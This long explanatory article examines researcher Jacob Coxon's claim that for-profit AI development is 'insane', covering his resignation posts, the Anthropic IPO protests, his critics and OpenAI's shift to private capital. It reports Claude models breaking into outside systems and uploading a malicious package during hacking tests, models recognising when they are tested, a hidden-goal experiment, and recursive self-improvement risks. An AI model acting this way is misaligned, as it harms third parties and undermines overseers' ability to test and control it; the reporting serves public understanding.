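# Jacob Coxon's claim that it is "insane" for companies to build advanced AI

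## What Coxon said on the day Anthropic went public

Jacob Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on large AI models at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for a few months at its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. He resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about both employers, which Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Coxon joined protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and spoke to the news agency AFP. "It's really insane that for-profit companies are the ones building this technology," he said, according to the English text of the interview in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026).

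Coxon called the day "a very strange day". He said that small non-profit organisations and university groups used to do this research but enormous companies now do it, and that the stock-market debut symbolised how far that change had gone. AFP noted in its longer French text, published by Boursorama as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. Coxon had left too early to collect his own Anthropic shares, but he still holds shares in OpenAI and has promised to give their value away.

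### What he meant by "this technology"

Coxon told AFP that chatbots are useful and advised ordinary users to keep using them, while bearing in mind that chatbots "are not the final form". He expects future systems to be able to do every kind of human work. He objects to companies building those systems and to how fast they are doing it, not to AI in general.

His specialty was pretraining, the first and largest stage in making such a model. Developers feed the model vast amounts of data, mostly text. The model predicts what comes next in each passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. Later stages of training turn it into an assistant that follows instructions.

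In September Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task. Thubron (2025), in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, describes it as a step beyond artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task a person can.

Whether such a system would be safe depends on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic set out to build a version of Claude with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether standard training would remove the hidden goal. Katja Grace,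 one of the people outside Anthropic's office on 19 November, argued against haste because giving AI systems more power is dangerous if nobody can tell what their aims are.

Most of the protest that day concerned recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and trains its own successors, each better at doing the same. Coxon described it to AFP as AIs that make smarter AIs. In KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, described a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments, share and analyse the results, propose hypotheses, and train and deploy new kinds of AI, all without human involvement. Coxon connected RSI to alignment, arguing that if decades of research shrink into months and researchers do not understand the systems doing it, the outcome could be very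 advanced and very dangerous AI, possibly by the end of 2027.

Journalists use the term RSI more loosely than Coxon does. In Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Bruno Ferreira applies it to any loop in which a model tests and improves itself, and bets that nearly every leading developer already runs one. Coxon and Kokotajlo mean something that has not happened yet. Kokotajlo spoke of companies "planning to automate" the whole process, and Coxon accused Anthropic of intending to start as early as next year. In a June 2026 post summarised by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic also use the term strictly, for AI systems that design, build and train their successors autonomously. The difference affects what Coxon is asking of companies. A company could give up RSI in the strict sense and still let its engineers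 write code with AI, but giving it up in the loose sense would mean abandoning the way it already works.

### What he asked for

Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI." He also wanted the company to lobby governments and work with other AI developers for a complete ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He said events are moving so fast that OpenAI and Anthropic have no choice but to coordinate and slow down.

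"The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action," Coxon told AFP. He thinks the problem is no longer a technical one. He would like to do safety research himself, but thinks too little time remains for it to help. In September he had mentioned one costly step governments might take, a temporary ban on making models any more capable.

He asked nothing of investors. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest. We have to stop RSI." The remark is surprising from someone who had just called for-profit AI insane on the day of a record share sale. It suggests he saw the sale as a symptom of the problem and would have made much the same complaint if it had failed.

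### Outside the office

Two groups with different aims protested outside Anthropic that day. The earlier protest was a rally calling for a ban on RSI, but not for an end to AI. Kokotajlo spoke there, and an AFP photographer photographed Coxon addressing the demonstrators. Rob Miles, who teaches the public about AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, also attended. Africanews reported in *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* that the crowd chanted for superintelligence at "a human pace" and held signs that spelled out RSI as "Really stupid idea".

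Stop AI, the civil-resistance group that took over at noon, goes further and seeks a permanent ban on developing both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its members blocked the entrance by sitting in front of it. San Francisco police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations. One was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, who had gone on hunger strike outside the same offices in September 2025. The group had also sung outside the building two days before the share debut. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) covers that earlier event, which is easy to confuse with the blockade.

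The protest was small, with crowd estimates ranging from about three dozen to more than 100. The low figure comes from The Guardian, as cited in UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, and covers people from two groups who had gathered by 11:00 a.m. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) puts the number at over 100, including Coxon. Pho (2026), who was on the scene for the local news site Mission Local, gives the same figure in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Pho adds that the crowd had thinned a great deal by the afternoon and that at least four people were in handcuffs by 2:30. The figures are compatible if the crowd grew after 11:00 and peaked around midday, which seems likely.

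About 30 people held a separate demonstration outside the Nasdaq building in New York, where police also made arrests. Their complaints, most of which have little to do with Coxon's argument, included the power of "tech oligarchs", the use of AI in immigration enforcement, and the danger that an investment bubble would burst and damage ordinary people's pensions.

### In what sense Anthropic is "private"

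AFP's French headline describes AI as in the hands of "géants privés" (private giants), but Coxon's own phrase was "for-profit companies". The distinction mattered that day because a private company, in stock-market terms, is one whose shares the general public cannot buy on an exchange, and Anthropic had just stopped being one. It had raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public.

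Anthropic's listing on 19 November allowed anyone with the money to buy shares in it. Decisions about advanced AI remained under company control, and no government or international body gained a say in what Anthropic trains or releases. In Coxon's complaint, then, "private" has to mean "not governmental" rather than "not listed on an exchange".

### Three claims in one sentence

Coxon's "insane" remark, read together with what else he said that day and in September, contains at least three separate claims: that the profit motive distorts decisions about safety, that competing companies cannot restrain themselves, and that no company has the right to take a risk that falls on everyone. The claims are easy to confuse because they all count against Anthropic and OpenAI as they are now. But each could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

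His wording points most directly to the complaint about profit. A company earns money when it releases a capable model and loses money when it waits, so the people who judge whether a model is safe enough always have a reason to decide that it is. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that a stock-market listing would make this worse by adding pressure on Anthropic to keep its lead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Shaunna Thomas of the campaign group Guardrails Action doubted that this helps much, arguing in Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* that the legal form does not remove the pressure for profit.

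Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposite view before ringing the Nasdaq bell that morning. Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*, reported his promise that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that if Anthropic makes the right choices on safety and still succeeds as a business, others in the industry will copy it, which he calls "a race to the top". This does answer the complaint about profit, since commercial success would spread caution, but it works only where caution and success go together. The best test is to look at cases in which a safety decision would have cost a company serious money, and to ask who had the power to make it and what they chose.

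Coxon's claim about competition would hold even if every AI developer were a non-profit. In his resignation posts, translated into Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he described Anthropic as a company that understands the stakes well but is still trapped. He said its people believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first despite the danger. That reasoning doesn't depend on greed, so a charity could follow it, as could a government that feared another government.

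This claim is in tension with his demand that Anthropic refuse RSI. If rivalry drives the company, refusing alone might leave the work to OpenAI or someone else. Coxon seems to see the difficulty, because he pairs the refusal with coordination and a ban that would bind everybody. His position is better described as the view that companies cannot hold back one at a time. In September he called himself optimistic about cooperation, and wrote that alarming incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on pace.

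The claim about rights would apply even to a careful non-profit with no rivals. Coxon wrote in September that entering the final stretch towards superintelligence is a reckless gamble that should not start from a private company's Slack, an office messaging app. His point is about who gets to decide, and it has force because Anthropic's own people do not deny the danger. In the documents for its share sale, Pho reports, the company warned that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from RSI.

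Evidence alone cannot settle a claim about rights, though it can show how large the risk is and whether the people who would bear it have had any say. The claim is also too broad as it stands. Carmakers, airlines and chemical plants all put outsiders at risk, and most people accept this because public authorities set limits and courts can award damages. Coxon would need to argue that extinction is a different kind of harm because no one would be left to compensate, or that the existing limits on AI developers are far too weak. The claim would also apply to a national government building advanced AI, since it answers to its own citizens but the risk would fall on people in every country. Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI, who was also outside the office that morning, asked for a global ban.

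## What Coxon saw, and what he stood to gain or lose

Coxon's warning drew attention because he had worked at both companies he accused. But most of it is not based on anything he saw there, and he has been fairly open about that. In an interview with TIME magazine, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control".

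### His two jobs

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in July 2023. His projects there included GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety seriously, he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

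TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which would leave him only about two months at Anthropic. Coxon said four months, which is more likely to be right because he was explaining how far he was from receiving his shares. Some headlines put his time at Anthropic at three years, but that is the total for both companies.

The dates and his specialty both limit what Coxon can vouch for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in July 2026, so if Coxon had joined Anthropic by early May, he learned of this as an outsider. A pretraining researcher sees early how capable the next model is likely to be, but other teams mostly run the safety tests, and senior managers decide what to release.

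### The seven posts

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a seven-post thread on X. The journalist Andy Revkin (2026) reproduced it in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. The thread's main claims have very different kinds of support.

| Post | What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Witnessed |
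| 1 | Neither company acts responsibly, and both are gambling with people's lives | Judgement |
| 2 | AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire real power | Forecast |
| 2 | Progress is not slowing | Observation that outsiders can check |
| 3 | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and some who sound calm in public are afraid in private | Heard from colleagues |
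| 3 | No other human activity is this dangerous | Judgement |
| 4 | Many at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake; people at Anthropic have, but feel they must get there first | His reading of colleagues |
| 5 | Entering the "endgame" is a gamble that no private company should launch | Judgement |
| 6 | American developers are now more likely to agree on pace, but the world is not on track to prevent a global race | Forecast |
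| 7 | Researchers should ask themselves whether to go along with this | Appeal |

Apart from his own employment, the closest Coxon comes to eyewitness evidence is in the third post. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". That is good evidence of what those people believe, since he heard them himself. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because their fear is only as informative as the reasons for it, which Coxon did not give.

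Coxon told WIRED that people at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", as reported in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He insisted that he was quoting colleagues word for word, and said they think Anthropic and its competitors will decide humanity's fate in that time. He told the Wall Street Journal that many people in the industry also talk of an "endgame", meaning the run-up to models that improve themselves.

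The fourth post is harder to check. Coxon didn't say how many people he meant by the "many" at OpenAI who fail to take the danger to heart, and he would have known some teams far better than others. He formed that impression over about three years, and his more flattering one of Anthropic's people over only four months.

His forecasts are the boldest part of the thread and have the least support within it. He did not explain how fast progress would lead to systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight". He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he also told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. He said today's models could at worst hack into something and do a lot of damage to infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outwit people on the scale that extinction would require.

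In the fifth post, Coxon came closest to his remark on the day of the share debut, calling entering the endgame "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He meant Slack fairly literally. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's employees have a Slack channel for discussing how powerful their models are, which he took as a sign of how much influence such companies have. He added, "It's kind of insane that it has to happen on the MacBooks" of some engineers in San Francisco. He would have expected a bunker in the desert, as he imagined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to have had.

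Coxon was already calling the arrangement insane ten weeks before he spoke to AFP, but he had a different alternative in mind. In September he compared the companies with the Manhattan Project, a secret military programme, and in November with small non-profits and university groups. These alternatives have little in common except that none of them answers to shareholders. The September comparison suggests that he was bothered by how casual the setting was for something so dangerous, and by who was in charge of it. He didn't complain about profit or investors in any of the seven posts.

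In the same post, Coxon also wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment", meaning to solve it in a hurry while the systems grow more capable, should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. One can accept this argument about the burden of proof without accepting his forecasts. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent could still think the companies should show why the risk is unavoidable before they take it.

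The seventh post asks researchers whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. RL, or reinforcement learning, is a stage of training in which software rewards a model for getting results. Coxon addressed this appeal to his former colleagues, which may be why the thread offers so little to anyone else. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the thread left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The criticism of the posts is fair, though Coxon had a clearer list of demands by November.

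### What he had not seen

A day after the thread, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He was worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in the oversight process.

He told WIRED much the same. Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and reports that he does not think it is cutting corners now. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI in its summer 2026 safety index, but by a much smaller margin. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, and both got a D+ for their handling of existential risk. The index covered evidence only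 up to 3 June, before the summer's hacking incidents became public.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he found Anthropic's safety work earnest, yet he also said that "neither company is acting responsibly." He seems to use "responsibly" in two ways. He no longer believes that any company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the industry slows down together. On that view, Anthropic can do its daily work with care and still be irresponsible, because nobody should attempt the project under these conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him the same way, noting that he did not call the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure around it.

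His statement to Axios should carry a good deal of weight. He had just left in protest and given up his shares, so he had every reason to mention a shortcut if he knew of one. Confidentiality might have kept him from describing a particular lapse, but it would not have obliged him to deny having seen any. However, four months is a short time, and a pretraining researcher might never hear of a compromise that managers made over a release. Even so, Coxon's testimony provides no evidence that commercial pressure has already distorted Anthropic's safety decisions.

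By November he sounded harsher. At Stanford University he said that the leading companies, "as financial entities", want to go as fast as possible and claim to support slowing down, without meaning it, to keep worried employees from leaving in large numbers. This claim about management's motives is hard to reconcile with the earnest efforts he had described two months before. He had not been back inside either company in the meantime, so this looks like a change of interpretation, perhaps a reasonable one, and should not count as new evidence from an insider.

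Coxon told Axios that models recognise when someone is testing them and "will think about the fact that they're being tested", which he called an everyday fact of working with them. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well in it and not in ordinary use. Coxon said his breaking point was the growing difficulty of monitoring models, combined with the pressure to win. He also thought that fear of rivals sometimes went too far at work, and spoke of "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helped to justify pressing ahead.

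### What Anthropic's own staff confirmed

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly within about a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance of that above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one.

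Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, made a longer statement in a personal capacity, which Nolan reported. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He said companies carry on anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon's thread mentions only the fear of competitors. Marks is therefore a better inside witness to the influence of money than Coxon was in September, though he cited no decision that money had changed.

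Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to think about how to stop it. Anthropic did not dispute the danger, telling WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the risks of AI. A few days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown.

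These statements show that Coxon did not invent or exaggerate the belief he reported, because the people who hold it said so under their own names. They are weaker evidence of how widely it is held. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Turner have all worked on AI safety, a field that attracts people who were already worried, and they do not speak for product engineers or sales staff. Hubinger's time frame is also longer than Coxon's. He spoke of the next decade, whereas Coxon wrote of the end of this one, little more than three years away. Marks came closer to Coxon's timing when he wrote that a catastrophe could happen in the next few years.

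None of this shows that the belief is true. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a calculation others could check. Colleagues who agree have not formed their views independently, since they read the same research, talk to one another and work with the same models. Nolan cites a somewhat more independent comparison, a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. These respondents were also guessing, but their answers show that concern on roughly Hubinger's scale was common in the field four years before Coxon resigned.

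Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is stronger evidence than the probability he gave, because he was describing the state of his own work rather than making a forecast. He leads the research that such a plan would have to come from. An outsider can doubt that superintelligence is near and still accept his word that Anthropic would not know how to align it.

### His shares, and the exchange at Stanford

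AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set time at the company. Coxon told Axios that the wait at Anthropic was six months. He left after four, so he received no shares. AFP's later, looser wording, that his shares had not "fully vested", could suggest that he kept some. He still owned shares in OpenAI and has never disclosed how many or what they are worth.

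Coxon removed one obvious motive by giving up his Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. If he had waited two more months, he would have owned part of a company then seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. Giving that up is decent evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

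Coxon's OpenAI shares could bias him in more than one direction. Warnings about all-powerful AI could raise the shares' value by working as advertising, or lower it by leading to laws that slow every developer down. Warnings that damage only Anthropic would help OpenAI a little, as its rival. That is some reason for caution about his demand on 19 November that Anthropic refuse to do RSI, because a refusal by Anthropic alone would probably help OpenAI. But he combined that demand with a call for a ban that would apply to everyone, and he had told WIRED that OpenAI was much the less responsible of the two companies. On balance, he has asked for things that would cost him money as a shareholder, so the shares give little reason to discount his warning.

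Keeping his shares made Coxon look bad. On 9 November, Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him why he hadn't given them up, at an event held by the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, as NDTV reported. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich pointed out that Coxon could take the moral high ground and wasn't doing so. Coxon said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything, then suggested that Reich could also stop asking. Reich called that a dodge, and Coxon agreed.

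Reich was asking whether the shares weakened Coxon's credibility, and his defence didn't address that. Coxon had already conceded that his case would be easier to make without them, which is a reason to give them up even if the donation itself achieves nothing. He seems to have accepted this, because by 19 November he had promised to give their value away. He still held the shares that day, but keeping the promise would remove most of his personal stake in OpenAI's share price.

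At Stanford he also said he was not sure that leaving had been right. He thought he might do at least as much good by staying and working on safety, and that he might go back to an AI company. Ten days later he told AFP that too little time was left for safety research to help. Those views are hard to reconcile, but his opinions may simply have been changing, as he had told the Stanford audience that he was confused about the whole situation. Either way, he is more confident that there is a danger than he is about what to do.

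Besides money, Coxon stood to gain attention and perhaps a new career. Gizmodo noted that he had a Wikipedia article within a day of the thread, and that he talked of becoming an independent commentator or working for an organisation that audits AI companies. Both careers depend on the public staying worried about AI. These rewards seem too small to explain giving up Anthropic shares, but they may well affect how strongly he states his views now that he has an audience.

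### What his critics say

The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most substantial objection to the claims themselves in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the talk of AI killing everyone concerns one narrow kind of system. An AI agent is an ordinary program that runs in a loop. It sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, updates its record of the situation and starts again. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. Newport says they become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, put few limits on what they may do, and leave them running for days without supervision. He proposes that developers stop building agents of that kind.

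This fits the summer's incidents quite well. Gonzales describes Anthropic's assessment of four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking exercises that were open to the internet by mistake. The models lacked the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic then re-ran the situation and told the model plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet. The model mostly stopped and never uploaded the package as it had before, though in 22 per cent of the runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

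The same assessment also partly supports Coxon. The models had discounted or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation after deciding that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong. A company that cannot say with confidence why its model attacked a stranger's computer lacks the "rigorous understanding" that Coxon asks about in his last post.

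Newport also seems to have mistaken what Hubinger fears. He guessed that Hubinger was "likely referring" to the agents behind the summer's attacks. But NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger's stated worry was superintelligence arising from RSI, not present models. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. They disagree with Newport over whether agents built on language models can ever become superintelligent. Newport thinks they cannot on their own, because the abilities of language models are too uneven. Rapid progress has made that position harder to defend, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. This progress does not prove Newport wrong about superintelligence.

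Newport's essay also raises a problem for the complaint about profit. He claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue, and guesses that they persist out of a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence. If so, removing the profit motive would not stop them. But he gives no revenue figures, and Marks, who works at one of the two companies, named commercial pressure as one of the causes.

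Other critics question Coxon's motives or those of the companies. Huamani (2026) noted for the Associated Press, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, that sceptics have long suspected AI firms of talking up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied in the thread that the fear is a marketing stunt. The blogger Zvi offers a better reply in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He writes that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from discussing the risk of extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning in order to talk. A company that wanted the publicity would encourage them to speak. Three current Anthropic employees did speak freely that week, so the discouragement cannot be total. But it is hard to see what a company preparing to sell shares would gain from its head of alignment science announcing that it has no plan.

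*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accuses Coxon of taking part in a premeditated media campaign. Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to give money or time where it will do the most good, and many of them regard the dangers of AI as a priority. The Stanford Review found that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. Three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which had helped organise an open letter in July about slowing AI development.

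These details do show that Coxon planned the publicity. He hardly hides this, and has said that he first decided only to leave and then realised that his resignation could be useful. Giving a newspaper an interview in advance is also an ordinary way to make an announcement, particularly for a man with no followers. The rest of the investigation traces who worked for whom, who funded whom and, in places, who dated whom. It contains no message or witness showing that anyone directed Coxon or told him what to write. AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement has no leader or official spokesperson, which also makes it a poor candidate for a conspiracy. Still, friends who share a cause probably cooperated to some extent.

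The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more personal charge in his essay *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon was a committed believer before he joined the labs. Coxon's own account supports only a weaker version. He chose Anthropic for its safety work, so he was concerned about safety before he arrived there, but that doesn't show what he believed when he joined OpenAI in 2023. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's alarm would owe less to what he saw at work, and his resignation would be weaker evidence that inside knowledge makes people pessimistic. His report of what colleagues believe would still stand, because Hubinger and Marks have independently confirmed it.

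The size of Coxon's audience is also weak evidence of whether he was right. His thread drew over 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg compares this with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. He suggests that the timing helped Coxon, because the public had by then turned against data centres. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

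Leike's much less famous post is better testimony than Coxon's on whether commercial pressure has already damaged safety. Leike had helped to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, and he wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon has never said that he saw this happen at Anthropic.

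## Why advanced AI is built by for-profit companies

OpenAI, which Leike accused of putting products ahead of safety, had no products in its early years. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. This fits Coxon's account to AFP that small non-profits and universities did this research before enormous companies took over, but that account is only partly true. Although universities did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, companies had reached the frontier before OpenAI existed.

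DeepMind, the London laboratory whose program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, began in 2010 as a start-up with private investors, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2017, as Contrary Research recounts, one of Google's own research groups published the transformer, the design that underlies both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported trial evidence that the new laboratory wanted to surpass Google, then the presumed leader. The non-profit period in Coxon's story lasted roughly four years and involved only one frontier laboratory, OpenAI.

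### From donations to investors

The cost of computing power ended that period. Developers can improve a model by making it larger, training it on more data or training it for longer, all of which take more computing. From 2017 OpenAI kept finding that more computing produced better results. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, played the equivalent of 180 years of games a day on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. It surprised professional players, although its learning algorithm was not new. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

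Donors had given far less. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* lists $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus computing credits and discounts of $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, for a total of about $240 million. *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in 2024 Amodei put the cost of training a model at around $100 million and said some current ones cost more like $1 billion. One billion-dollar model would have cost about four times the total of OpenAI's listed donations.

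Investors had the money, but anyone who puts billions into research that may fail wants a large share of the gains if it succeeds. To attract them, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in 2019, controlled by the non-profit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any further returns would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch pointed out that the cap was hardly a limit, since someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after making $1 billion. Employees also received stakes, because OpenAI had to compete for them with firms that paid in shares.

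As precautions, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. It required investors to agree in writing that the mission came before their returns, and said it would concentrate on research rather than commercial products. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, though critical, emphasizes these safeguards and gives the same reason for the change, that OpenAI believed it needed more capital than it could raise in donations.

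Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That is about 95 times the cash that donors had given. Once ChatGPT had customers, sales also began to pay for computing. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. In each year, revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt.

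OpenAI takes this as evidence that more computing brings in more revenue. The figures are equally consistent with revenue growth leading to more computing, because a company with more customers buys more computing to serve them. Either way, a laboratory that funds its next model from sales of its last one depends on those sales continuing.

This argument for private capital shows only that a laboratory needed investors if it wanted to stay at the frontier. OpenAI chose the pace that made its costs so high. Computing gets cheaper over time, so a laboratory willing to reach the same point some years later would have needed less money. OpenAI's founders had set out to overtake Google, which ruled out waiting.

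### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

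The board's legal power was never in doubt, and neither investors nor courts overruled it. But without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little, either as a business or as a means of making AI safe, and an investor had offered to hire them.

It is hard to say how much of this was about money. Employees were about to sell some of their stakes in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They may also have liked Altman, or resented the directors for explaining so little. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, so it had not told employees to choose between safety and profit. The episode is therefore good evidence that a non-profit board can lose to a united staff with a wealthy backer, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous project and said why.

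### OpenAI drops the cap

By December 2024, OpenAI wanted more money than it could attract with a cap on investors' returns. It said that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", which meant ordinary shares with no cap. In 2025 it added that the cap had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did once there were many strong competitors.

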